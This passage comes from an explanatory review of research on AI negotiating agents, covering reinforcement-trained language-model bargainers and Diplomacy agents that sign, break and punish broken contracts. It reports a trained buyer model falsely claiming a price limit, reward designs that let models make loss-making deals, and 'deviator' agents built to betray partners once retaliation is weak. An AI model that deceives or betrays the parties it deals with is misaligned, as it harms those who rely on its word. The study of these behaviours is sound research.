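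Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion. They may be right, but they did not test the same offers with different wording, and the arguments in the cologne dialogue are only a tight budget and a "best offer". The buyer faced only one seller, so it may equally have learned how low that seller would go.

Opening with an ambitious offer, which negotiators call anchoring, appears in the other studies too. Hua and colleagues report that 78% of their trained buyer's openings were below its target price, compared with 3% before training. Tabacof and Joglekar's untrained sellers mostly opened with small talk. After training at the higher of two main settings, the 12B seller named contract terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations and the 31B seller in almost all. Those openings would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller on a scale from 0 to 1, and after concessions the final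 deals were worth about 0.13 less. Anchoring can't fully explain the gains from training, though, because the 4.5B seller gained the most and named terms in only 21% of its openings.

A tournament between models not trained to bargain supports the same conclusion. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. As seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. It earned the largest share of the gains and closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. As buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, yet it earned the smallest share of the gains (24%) and closed the smallest share of possible deals (86%).

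Published dialogues also suggest that training makes a model more careful with its private limit. The untrained cologne buyer announced its budget, while the trained one falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, though it had also let slip that $25 was under its budget. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write down a guess about its counterpart's preferences before acting and a prediction of the counterpart's next move afterwards. Imitating these notes improved results more than imitating the moves alone. Of the two skills, only predicting the next move was associated with better deals.

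### Why some negotiations should fail

A high deal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model bargains well, because some negotiations should end without a deal. In about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so any deal would have left someone worse off. An ideal pair would agree in about 65% of negotiations, and a pair that always agreed would make a harmful deal in the rest.

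Even where a deal would benefit both sides, private information makes some failures unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller of one item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private, and each comes independently from a known continuous range. The ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. The theorem rules out any protocol that meets all of these conditions:

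- the parties trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, and only then;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- each party's strategy is its best response to the other's;
- no outsider adds money.

A buyer who values an item highly gains by pretending to value it less, and a seller gains by exaggerating its cost, so some trades that would benefit both don't happen.

A simple auction shows how large the loss is. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid b and the seller an ask a. If b is at least a, they trade at the midpoint between the two.

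Suppose each party's offer is a straight-line function of its private number. Let L be the lowest ask the seller ever makes and H the highest bid the buyer ever makes. If the buyer raises its bid slightly, it wins a few more trades worth v − b each, but pays half the increase on all the trades it would have made anyway, which are in proportion to b − L. The best bid balances the two, so v − b = (b − L)/2. The seller's condition is the mirror image, a − c = (H − a)/2. These give

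$$b = \frac{2v + L}{3}, \qquad a = \frac{2c + H}{3}$$

The lowest ask comes from a seller with no cost, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Hence L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the rules become

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.517, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

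For a gap g = v − c between 0 and 1, the probability density is 1 − g. The expected gains from making every worthwhile trade, and from making only the trades that this auction allows, are

$$\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \int_{1/4}^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}$$

The auction therefore captures 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no other protocol does better on average in this case. The parties agree only 28% of the time overall, and in 56% of the cases where a trade would help both. This 56% is much lower than the share of gains captured because the trades they miss are worth 0.12 on average, while the ones they make are worth 0.5.

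The 84% maximum does not apply to language models, because they bargain under different rules and may not play their best responses. A model that readily reveals the worst terms it would accept will close more deals than the theorem allows between two strategic parties, but its owner will get worse terms.

Tabacof and Joglekar's game has no such conflict between reaching a deal and scoring well, because even the worst contract scores more than the −0.3 for failing to agree. Agreeing is therefore always the better choice, so the agreement rate reveals little. The 12B seller closed almost every negotiation both before and after training, while its average score rose from 0.525 to 0.601. After training at the lower setting, the 2.3B seller's agreement rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, but the average score of its completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496. With failures counted at −0.3, its overall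 average barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.424.

### When walking away earns the same as a bad deal

Bergemann and colleagues first trained their models to imitate negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then used GRPO to train the models in negotiations against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Imitation made the models bargain harder. The 8B seller's share of the gains against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But more negotiations failed, especially for the 14B seller, whose agreement rate in feasible scenarios fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The 14B seller then closed 99.0% of feasible negotiations with 40.2% of the gains, nearly the same share as before any training (39.4%).

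The two stages also had opposite effects on how often the 8B seller accepted a loss. In scenarios where no deal could benefit both sides, it did so in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller rarely accepted a loss at any stage.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for a deal at a loss and for walking away. Suppose the seller attempts an impossible scenario eight times, walking away in seven and selling below cost in one. If the attempts are otherwise alike, all eight earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the bad sale would earn −1, so it would get a credit of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4.

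This explains the bad deals but not all of the lost gains. After imitation training, the 8B buyer closed 69.8% of feasible negotiations with GPT-4.1 as the seller and took a 40.8% share of the gains in those deals, or about 28% of all the gains available. After reinforcement learning its share was 20.4%, so it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every feasible negotiation. The bargaining part of the reward therefore favoured the buyer's earlier strategy. Other parts may have outweighed it, since the buyer could earn up to 1.5 points for well-formed and consistent moves but at most 1 for the bargain. Negotiations that grew too long for the model to process also scored zero, which may have favoured quick settlements.

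A reward can also make poor deals unattractive without punishing them. For dividing items, Hua and colleagues first find the most that the agent could get in a split that is Pareto optimal and leaves neither party preferring the other's bundle. They then bend the reward so that it rises fastest around that point. With z for the agent's score and m for this reference point, both as fractions of the maximum, the reward is

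$$r = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In the earlier example with three books, three hats and a ball, m is 0.7 for both parties. Going from 6 points to 7 raises the reward from 0.44 to 0.60, while going from 0 to 1 raises it by only 0.02, so an agent trained this way has little to gain from accepting a deal worth very few points.

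### Does a larger model learn more?

Liu and colleagues conclude that training matters far more than size, because their trained 30B buyer beat models with up to a trillion parameters. But they trained only one size and compared it with larger models without that training. Their buyer also had a lot of room to improve before training. It gave away its budget and lost a point whenever it exceeded that budget, which GPT-5.4 never did.

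Tabacof and Joglekar directly compared seller models of different sizes. They trained each seller against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested it in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also tried two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters.

| Seller | Untrained score | Standard rate, 104 steps | Tripled rate, 56 steps |
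|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, larger models gained more and the smallest gained nothing. At triple that rate, the 4.5B seller gained most, and the 2.3B seller also improved, which tests at the standard rate alone would have missed. Even after training, both of the smaller sellers scored below the untrained 12B model. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones, so size may not explain the gap.

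The 4.5B seller did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) did in the same role. When trained separately for each task, Hua and colleagues' 4B model averaged 0.619, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.2 (0.613) but below GPT-5.5 (0.708).

| Task | Untrained 4B | 4B trained on the task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
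| Camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job contract | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Meeting times | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |

Model size may matter most at the start of training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Hua and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not improve their 4B model on Craigslist prices, because it almost never tried an ambitious opening offer. The model had to imitate examples first. Liu and colleagues' 30B buyer discovered low opening offers within a few steps, without examples. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to size alone.

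### New surplus or a larger share?

When the parties negotiate only a price, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller, so training can create surplus only by producing deals that would otherwise have failed. In the cologne example, both versions of the buyer reached a deal, so the whole $26 improvement came out of the seller's profit.

Liu and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of how much of their buyer's overall improvement came from additional deals and how much came from the seller. If the gain available in each feasible scenario is 1, the buyer got about 0.18 per negotiation before training and the seller got 0.56, with the rest lost to failed negotiations. After training, the buyer got 0.77 and the seller 0.15. The buyer's share rose by about 0.60, of which 0.19 came from additional deals and 0.41 from the seller.

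Contracts with several terms leave more room for both sides to gain, because each can concede what matters less to it. Tabacof and Joglekar measured how both parties fared in the scenarios where a seller reached a deal both before and after training.

| Seller | Learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
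| 12B | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5B | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3B | Ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, the two largest sellers took around nine tenths of their gain from the buyer. At the tripled rate, they took about half from the buyer, though they gained at least as much overall. All these sellers had the same reward, which did not depend on the buyer's result, so the reward alone does not determine how much of a seller's gain is new value rather than value taken from the buyer.

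The distinction between finding better trades and claiming a larger share matters most if both sides use trained agents. Finding better trades would still help both, but a seller's skill at claiming a larger share might be offset by a buyer's equal skill. The partner stayed fixed during training in these experiments, so they don't show what would happen if both agents learned.

### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar tasks

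Training against a fixed partner also raises a problem seen in 2017, when agents learned tactics that worked only on the partner they practised with. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4 as seller, and its reported reward was 0.408, compared with 0.766 against its practice partner. GPT-5.4 as buyer got only 0.182 from the same seller, although it reached agreement in 91% of negotiations and the trained buyer in 75%. The figure of 0.408 is doubtful, because the paper gives the same number for the buyer's share in completed deals. With a quarter of negotiations earning nothing, the average reward should be about 0.31, which would still put the trained buyer well ahead.

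The trained buyer also stayed ahead when the practice seller was prompted to beg, hurl insults or refuse nearly every offer. Against the seller that refused nearly every offer, it closed 40% of negotiations, compared with less than 7% for GPT-5.4, but its reward was only 0.117, so firmness is still a good defence against a trained negotiator.

Tabacof and Joglekar give the clearest case of a tactic that failed to carry over to other buyers. They trained one 2.3B seller at ten times the standard rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. All of the improvement came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, a model related to its practice partners. With Claude Sonnet 5, it did no better than before training. Its messages also became repetitive, and more than half began with "I appreciate". The average score showed neither problem, and the seller would have looked like a success if it had been tested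 only with buyers related to its practice partners.

Skills learned by imitation may transfer better to new opponents. Bergemann and colleagues' 8B buyer did not train against o3-mini, but when o3-mini was selling the cheapest fifth of products, the buyer's share of the gain rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after imitating DeepSeek-R1. The imitation stage seems to have taught the buyer to scale its offers to the product's value.

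How well a bargaining skill transfers to a new task depends on how similar the tasks are. When Hua and colleagues trained their model only on Craigslist prices, its score on the other price task rose from 0.174 to 0.491. Training only on that other task raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Both models had imitated examples before reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from imitation. Learning to divide books and hats helped a little with dividing camping supplies, and vice versa. Learning to schedule meetings lowered the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the job contract score from 0.479 to 0.311.

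Tabacof and Joglekar found much weaker evidence of transfer, even though their new task, selling a used car, had the same structure as the training tasks. Only two of eight trained sellers improved by more than chance could explain. The difference between the studies may be due more to the size of the test than to a real disagreement. The sellers gained less than 0.1 even on the full set of tasks, and with 128 car negotiations per seller, the margin of error was about 0.03. The transfer between Hua and colleagues' two price tasks was several times larger and much easier to detect.

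The order of training matters for an agent that has to do several kinds of bargaining. Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six tasks in turn, putting meetings first, so that later training could repair the damage, and the two price tasks next to each other. It averaged 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.56 for an order chosen to be bad. In the best order, the model finished with 0.742 on meetings, while a model trained only on meetings scored 0.540, so practice at bargaining over goods appears to have helped with scheduling once the model had learned the basics.

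## How do agents agree on a joint plan, and do they keep to it?

In the negotiations described so far, there were two parties, and a program enforced whatever they agreed. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and nothing stops a player from promising one move and making another. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses Diplomacy to study how agents can agree on a joint plan and under what conditions they carry it out.

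### A game that nobody wins alone

The board is a map of Europe divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player commands several armies and fleets, and whoever owns a majority of the supply centres wins. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so a player needs two units working together to overcome one that resists.

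*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example in which France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders its unit in Munich to the same place, so neither gets in. If France also orders its unit in Marseilles to support the move, it has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont, and then neither France nor Germany gets into Burgundy. France and Germany would therefore each gain from an understanding with Italy.

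Only one player can win Diplomacy, so the seven players' win probabilities add up to 1 (if a draw counts as a win shared among the survivors). Whatever two players gain from a deal therefore comes out of the other five's chances of winning. This differs from dividing books and hats between two parties, where a good deal created value by giving each item to whoever wanted it more.

Players call their messages "press". Researchers often used the silent version, No-Press Diplomacy, because the full game was too hard for their programs. Others tried Restricted-Press, in which programs exchange messages in a fixed format. The annual competition for negotiating programs included Diplomacy in 2017 and 2018, and according to *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, no entrant did significantly better than a program that never negotiated. *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*,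 a results page from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, lists a winner for 2019, so negotiation was beginning to help by then.

Kramár and colleagues also used fixed message formats, but more recent work has moved towards ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) contrasts the older formats with CICERO, a program from Meta that negotiates in free-form English. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, presents software that lets any large language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training.

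### Learning to play in silence

Kramár and colleagues started with agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained to play Diplomacy without communicating. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly in Diplomacy because the players have so many possible moves. A chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn, while the seven players in Diplomacy have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions. An earlier program, DipNet, learned to imitate moves from about 150,000 human games, but its designers could not improve it much with a standard reinforcement learning method.

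Anthony and colleagues also started from imitation. They trained a policy network to predict the orders that people gave, and a value network to predict each player's chance of winning from a given position. They then improved both with a procedure called sampled best response. To choose its orders in position s, player i draws a set of candidate actions from its policy, where an action means a full set of orders for all its units. It also draws M samples of what the other six players might do. For each candidate c it calculates

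$$\hat Q_i(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_i\big(T(s,\,(c,\,a_{-i}^m))\big)$$

where a₋ᵢᵐ is the m-th sample of the others' actions, T works out the next position from everyone's orders, and Vᵢ is the value network's estimate of player i's chance of winning. The player takes the candidate with the highest average. All the candidates face the same M samples, so that none looks better merely because it drew easier opponents.

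Agents that chose their orders this way played many games against each other. New networks then learned to predict the improved choices and the results of those games, and the process repeated. Anthony and colleagues call this best response policy iteration. In the simplest version, each generation learns to beat the one before it. In two other versions, each generation responds to a mixture of all the earlier ones, which is meant to keep training from cycling through the same strategies.

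One trained agent playing against six copies of DipNet scored between 19% and 26%, depending on the version, where an equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. One copy of DipNet playing against six trained agents scored 2.3% at best. But a single opponent designed to exploit the trained agents won up to 48% of its games against six copies of them.

Kramár and colleagues reused the policy and value networks without further training. They designed the rest by hand, including the protocols, the method of valuing a contract and the rules for accepting one. The agents had therefore learned to play Diplomacy through reinforcement learning, but had not learned to negotiate. The bargaining agents of 2017 and the language models of 2026, by contrast, changed their offers based on which ones had brought more reward.

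### Peace treaties and exact orders

A contract between two players, i and j, is a pair D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ) that covers only the coming turn. Rᵢ is the set of actions that player i may still take, and Rⱼ is the same for player j. A player who takes an action outside their own set breaks the contract. In one example, the Red player may not move a unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move one from Piedmont to Marseilles, while the Green player must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. The contract doesn't restrict their other units.

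Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is a promise of peace. Neither may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help another unit to do so. Each player decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the others, and a contract takes effect only if both players propose it. A player at peace with several others must choose an action that all its contracts allow.

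In the Propose-Choose protocol, each contract specifies an exact order for every unit of both players, so Rᵢ and Rⱼ contain one action each. Each player first proposes at most one contract to each of the other six players, then chooses one from the up to twelve contracts it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. To make a deal more likely, a player can indicate that it would also accept the other contract proposed between it and its chosen partner. If both players do this but prefer different contracts, the program picks one of the two at random.

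Since each of the seven players can choose only one contract, at most three pairs can reach a deal per turn, whereas Mutual Proposal allows up to 21 peace contracts. Players therefore compete for partners. If France offers Italy a contract that mainly benefits France, Italy will probably choose one from another player.

### How an agent values a contract

To value a contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it. It begins by restricting the policies of the two players involved. If πᵢ(s, a) is the probability that player i takes action a in position s, the restricted policy is

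$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(s,a')} & \text{if } a \in R_i \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a player would take one of three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a contract rules out the first. The other two then have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the player's relative preference between them doesn't change.

Next, the agent draws M joint actions, using the restricted policies for the two partners and the ordinary policies for everyone else. It computes the position each joint action leads to, uses the value network to estimate its own chance of winning from there, and averages the estimates.

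Kramár and colleagues call the method for peace contracts restriction simulation sampling. The agent estimates its chance of winning with peace and without it, and proposes peace if the first estimate is higher. Both estimates use the same sampled actions, except that the agent redraws any that would break the peace, so the difference between the estimates depends less on luck. The agent doesn't check whether peace would also help the other player. It doesn't need to, because the contract takes effect only if both players propose it.

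Exact orders are harder, because any action by one player can be paired with any action by the other, which makes too many pairs to evaluate. The method for this protocol, mutually beneficial deal sampling, reduces the number. For each partner, the agent samples many possible actions for both sides and keeps the best few for each. It ranks them by a weighted sum of its own chance of winning and the partner's, with less weight on the partner's. If it considered only its own chance, it might discard actions that help the partner, such as supporting the partner's attack, and have little to offer. Each pairing of the remaining actions, one from each side, is a candidate contract.

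The agent chooses among these candidates using the Nash bargaining solution, which scores a contract by multiplying the two players' gains in their chances of winning, provided that both gain. It first estimates their chances without a deal by assuming that each player would take its best selfish action. But a player that turns down one partner may find another, so these estimates can be too low. The agent therefore simulates negotiations among all seven players, assuming that each pair would settle on its highest-scoring contract. It then raises each player's no-deal estimate toward what that player could get with its best alternative partner, and repeats the calculation. It moves the estimates only part of the way each time, since otherwise the simulated players might keep switching partners indefinitely.

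Suppose that without a deal, France has a 0.20 chance of winning and Italy has a 0.10 chance. A contract with Germany would raise Italy's chance to 0.13.

| Contract | France's chance | Italy's chance | Score if Italy's no-deal payoff is 0.10 | Score if it is 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.0012 | Italy would refuse |
| B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |

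France would propose contract B if it ignored Germany, but when it takes Germany into account, it proposes contract C, which is better for Italy. An outside offer also strengthened a party's bargaining position when two parties divided books and hats, but the value of that offer was given, whereas here it depends on what every other pair might agree.

In the choosing phase, the agent scores the contracts that players have proposed. For each partner, it finds the contract that scores highest under the Nash solution, which sets how the two players would share the gain from their deal. It then chooses the partner whose contract gives it the best chance of winning.

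### What a binding contract is worth

In the first experiments, agents could not break their contracts. Kramár and colleagues put between one and six negotiators in each game and filled the remaining places with silent agents. Both kinds used the same networks and the same procedure for sampling orders, so any difference in their results came from the contracts. Each comparison covered 10,000 games.

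Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, as one would expect, since each additional negotiator gives the others another possible partner.

With six negotiators and one silent agent, the ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator won about 15.6% of the games and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven identical agents would each win 14.3%, whether all of them could negotiate or none could. The negotiators were therefore only slightly better off than if nobody could negotiate, while the silent agent lost more than half of its chance of winning. So the ratio mostly measures the harm of being left out of other players' agreements, and a similar experiment could turn out quite differently in a game where deals create new value.

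It is also unclear how much of the gap between the protocols comes from the protocols themselves. Mutual Proposal used peace contracts, which only forbid attacks, whereas Propose-Choose used contracts that specify exact orders, so two players could combine their units in one attack. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that agents might do better under Mutual Proposal with another kind of contract. Under Propose-Choose, the negotiators also didn't consider deals with silent agents, so they never wasted their one choice on a player that couldn't accept.

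### When promises can be broken

The actual rules of Diplomacy don make agreements binding, so Kramár and colleagues next introduced agents that could break them, called deviators. A simple deviator signs contracts like any other negotiator, then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. It also doesn't use the information in the contract about its partner's next move.

A conditional deviator simulates the coming turn, assuming that its partners will keep to their contracts. It finds its best action overall and the best action its own contracts allow. If the best action overall gives it even a slightly higher chance of winning, it breaks the contract.

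Suppose that in the earlier example France and Italy have agreed on exact orders. France will move from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, and Italy's unit in Piedmont will stay where it is. Players in Diplomacy normally have to guess what the others will do, but Italy now knows France's orders. If Italy would rather keep France out of Burgundy, it can attack Marseilles, certain that this will cut off the support.

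Kramár and colleagues tested between one and six deviators against negotiators that always kept their contracts. Even the simple deviators did significantly better than the negotiators, and the conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the negotiators. If a single deviator wins three times as often as each of the other six players, it wins a third of all games and each of the others wins a ninth.

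This result shows what happens to agents that cannot respond to a breach. Even after a partner has broken nine contracts in a row, these agents will sign a tenth and plan their moves as though the partner will keep it, which hardly any human player would do.

The deviators value and accept contracts exactly as the honest negotiators do, assuming that both sides will comply. They consider whether to break a contract only after they have signed it. A deviator that chose contracts in order to break them might do even more damage.

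### Refusing to deal, and hitting back

The obvious remedy is to stop dealing with anyone who breaks a contract. Kramár and colleagues built agents, called binary negotiators, that do this. After each turn, the agent checks its partner's orders against the contract, which is easy because all orders are public. If the partner broke the contract, the agent makes no more contracts with that partner for the rest of the game.

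This greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage, but deviators could still win more often when there were few binary negotiators. A deviator that loses a partner keeps whatever it gained from the breach. Refusing to deal with the deviator also hurts the victim, which loses a possible partner.

Sanctioning agents go further. After player j breaks a contract with player i, a sanctioning agent i chooses the action that maximises

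$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s')$$

where s′ is the next position and α sets how much weight the agent puts on harming the deviator. With α = 0 it would carry on as before, and with a very large α it would care only about making the deviator lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, so the agent accepts a loss of one percentage point in its own chance of winning if that costs the deviator more than one. If several players have broken contracts with it, it subtracts the chances of all of them. It always keeps its own contracts.

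Sanctioning agents were a much stronger defence. When they outnumbered the conditional deviators, they won far more often than the deviators did. Both kinds of defensive agent behave like ordinary negotiators until somebody breaks a contract with them, so they keep all the benefits of negotiating when the other players are honest.

Punishing a deviator can lower the punisher's own chance of winning, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sanctioning agent picks the option that maximizes its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. The first option gives the agent a 0.20 chance and the deviator 0.30, and the second gives the agent 0.17 and the deviator 0.20. It chooses the second, because 0.17 − 0.20 is greater than 0.20 − 0.30. The agent gives up 3 percentage points to take 10 from the deviator, and the other five players gain all 13 without doing anything.

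### A deviator that waits for its moment

Conditional deviators are easy to deter because they break contracts for the slightest gain and so provoke retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which behaves as an honest negotiator until the first turn on which two conditions hold, and as a conditional deviator from then on.

The first condition is that the immediate gain from breaking the contract, φ, must exceed a threshold. This gain is the difference between the agent's chance of winning with its best action overall and with its best action within its contracts. The second is that the threat of retaliation, ψ, must be below another threshold. If qᵢ is the deviator's own chance of winning after the breach, and qⱼ that of its strongest contract partner, then

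$$\psi = \min\big(q_j,\; 1 - q_i - q_j\big)$$

The threat is small when the partner is too weak to do much harm, or when it is so far ahead of the remaining players that it would be trying to stop the deviator anyway. If the deviator's chance is 0.45, ψ is 0.05 whether the partner's chance is 0.05 or 0.50. If the deviator's chance is 0.20 and the partner's is 0.35, ψ is 0.35, and a breach would turn a strong player with other possible targets against the deviator.

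Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by trying a grid of values, playing over 40,000 games at each setting with one deviator and six sanctioning agents. The deviator's learning consists entirely of this search for two numbers. The best settings gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the deviator honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
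| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Deviator's win rate compared with a sanctioning agent's | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

Betrayal looks rarer when measured by the share of contracts honoured than by the share of games with a breach. If an agent signs one contract on each of 100 turns in every game and breaks only the last, it honours 99% of its contracts but betrays someone in every game. The learned deviator rarely breached by either measure, breaking a contract in only a few of its games.

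The 53% also doesn't show that breaking a contract wins games. The deviator breaks one only when it has much to gain and its partners can do little about it, and a player in that position may already have been winning. Its overall results are a better guide. Its 1.7% advantage means it won about 14.5% of all games, compared with about 14.3% for each sanctioning agent. On a rough calculation that assumes one winner per game, chance alone could shift the ratio between these rates by nearly 3% either way in 40,000 games. The 1.7% is also the best result from several settings, which tends to make it too high. Kramár and colleagues describe a slight advantage, but it would be hard to distinguish from none without many more games.

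People who play Diplomacy sometimes keep their promises for most of the game and then break one at a decisive moment. Kramár and colleagues found it striking that their deviator agent behaved similarly, and suggest that the game's design may explain this, since it rewards breaking a promise when the victim can't retaliate. The similarity also comes partly from the rule they gave the deviator, which was to wait until the gain was large and the victim's response would be weak, so the search could only decide how long it should wait.

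### Would the sanctions last?

These experiments support the claim that an agent facing six reliable punishers does best to keep nearly all its contracts. The main experiments did not test whether agents would keep punishing if they could learn to stop. α stayed at 1, so sanctioning agents kept making sacrifices to punish whether or not it helped them win.

Repeated games show what a stable threat looks like. Suppose two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 for a lone defector) over and over with discount factor γ, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

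$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when γ is at least 0.5. The threat is credible because once cooperation has ended, defecting is each agent's best reply to the other. Neither has to make a sacrifice to carry it out.

Diplomacy lacks both features that make this work. The game ends, so a player that breaks a contract late leaves little time for others to punish it. A sanctioning agent also makes a sacrifice that benefits other players. In a supplementary analysis, Kramár and colleagues considered sanctioning agents that could break contracts themselves or stop punishing when it required a large sacrifice. They found that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium, meaning that an individual agent can still gain a little by changing its behaviour. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that such incentives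 could gradually weaken cooperation. They suggest that agents may need to meet again in later games or have a system for tracking reputations.

Reputation would have mattered even within one game. Defensive agents react only when a partner breaks a contract with them, so a deviator that betrays France can go on signing contracts with Italy. If all six other players reacted to every breach, a deviator would lose more by betraying a partner, and the victim would not have to punish it alone.

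A more capable deviator, however, might do better than the one Kramár and colleagues tested. Theirs could adjust only two thresholds and could not choose which contracts to propose, so 1.7% is not an upper limit on what a deviator could gain. It also estimated the consequences of a breach crudely, because its value network came from silent games, where no one makes or breaks agreements. Its estimates therefore include neither the loss of future deals nor the effect of sanctions. This partly explains why conditional deviators break contracts so readily, and the two thresholds only roughly correct for it.

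The contracts were probably also easier to keep than many human agreements, because both sides act at the same moment and the obligation ends with the turn. France cannot agree to help Italy this turn in return for Italy's help on the next. Italy would be more tempted to break such a deal, because it would already have received France's help when its own turn to help came. Three players also cannot sign a joint contract against a fourth. Everyone sees all the orders, so no one can break a contract secretly or dispute whether a breach occurred.

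All the players in these experiments also used the same underlying networks, so an agent simulating its opponents had an unusually good model of them. Against people, or agents with different training, it would more often misjudge which contracts the others would accept and when they would break a contract. Agents trained in self-play had a similar advantage when they divided books and hats, but lost it when they negotiated with people.

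Kramár and colleagues see treating playing and negotiating separately as one of the main limitations of their work. They trained the networks to play without contracts and added the negotiation algorithms afterwards, so the agents could not learn plans that depend on a partner's promise. The researchers suggest training both skills together, which would require agents to learn when a contract is worth signing.

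## Can agents learn to commit themselves?

The Diplomacy agents followed their designers' rules for valuing and signing contracts. In other experiments, agents learn for themselves when to make a binding promise. Researchers give them this option because agents that learn only to increase their own reward often miss agreements that would benefit all of them.

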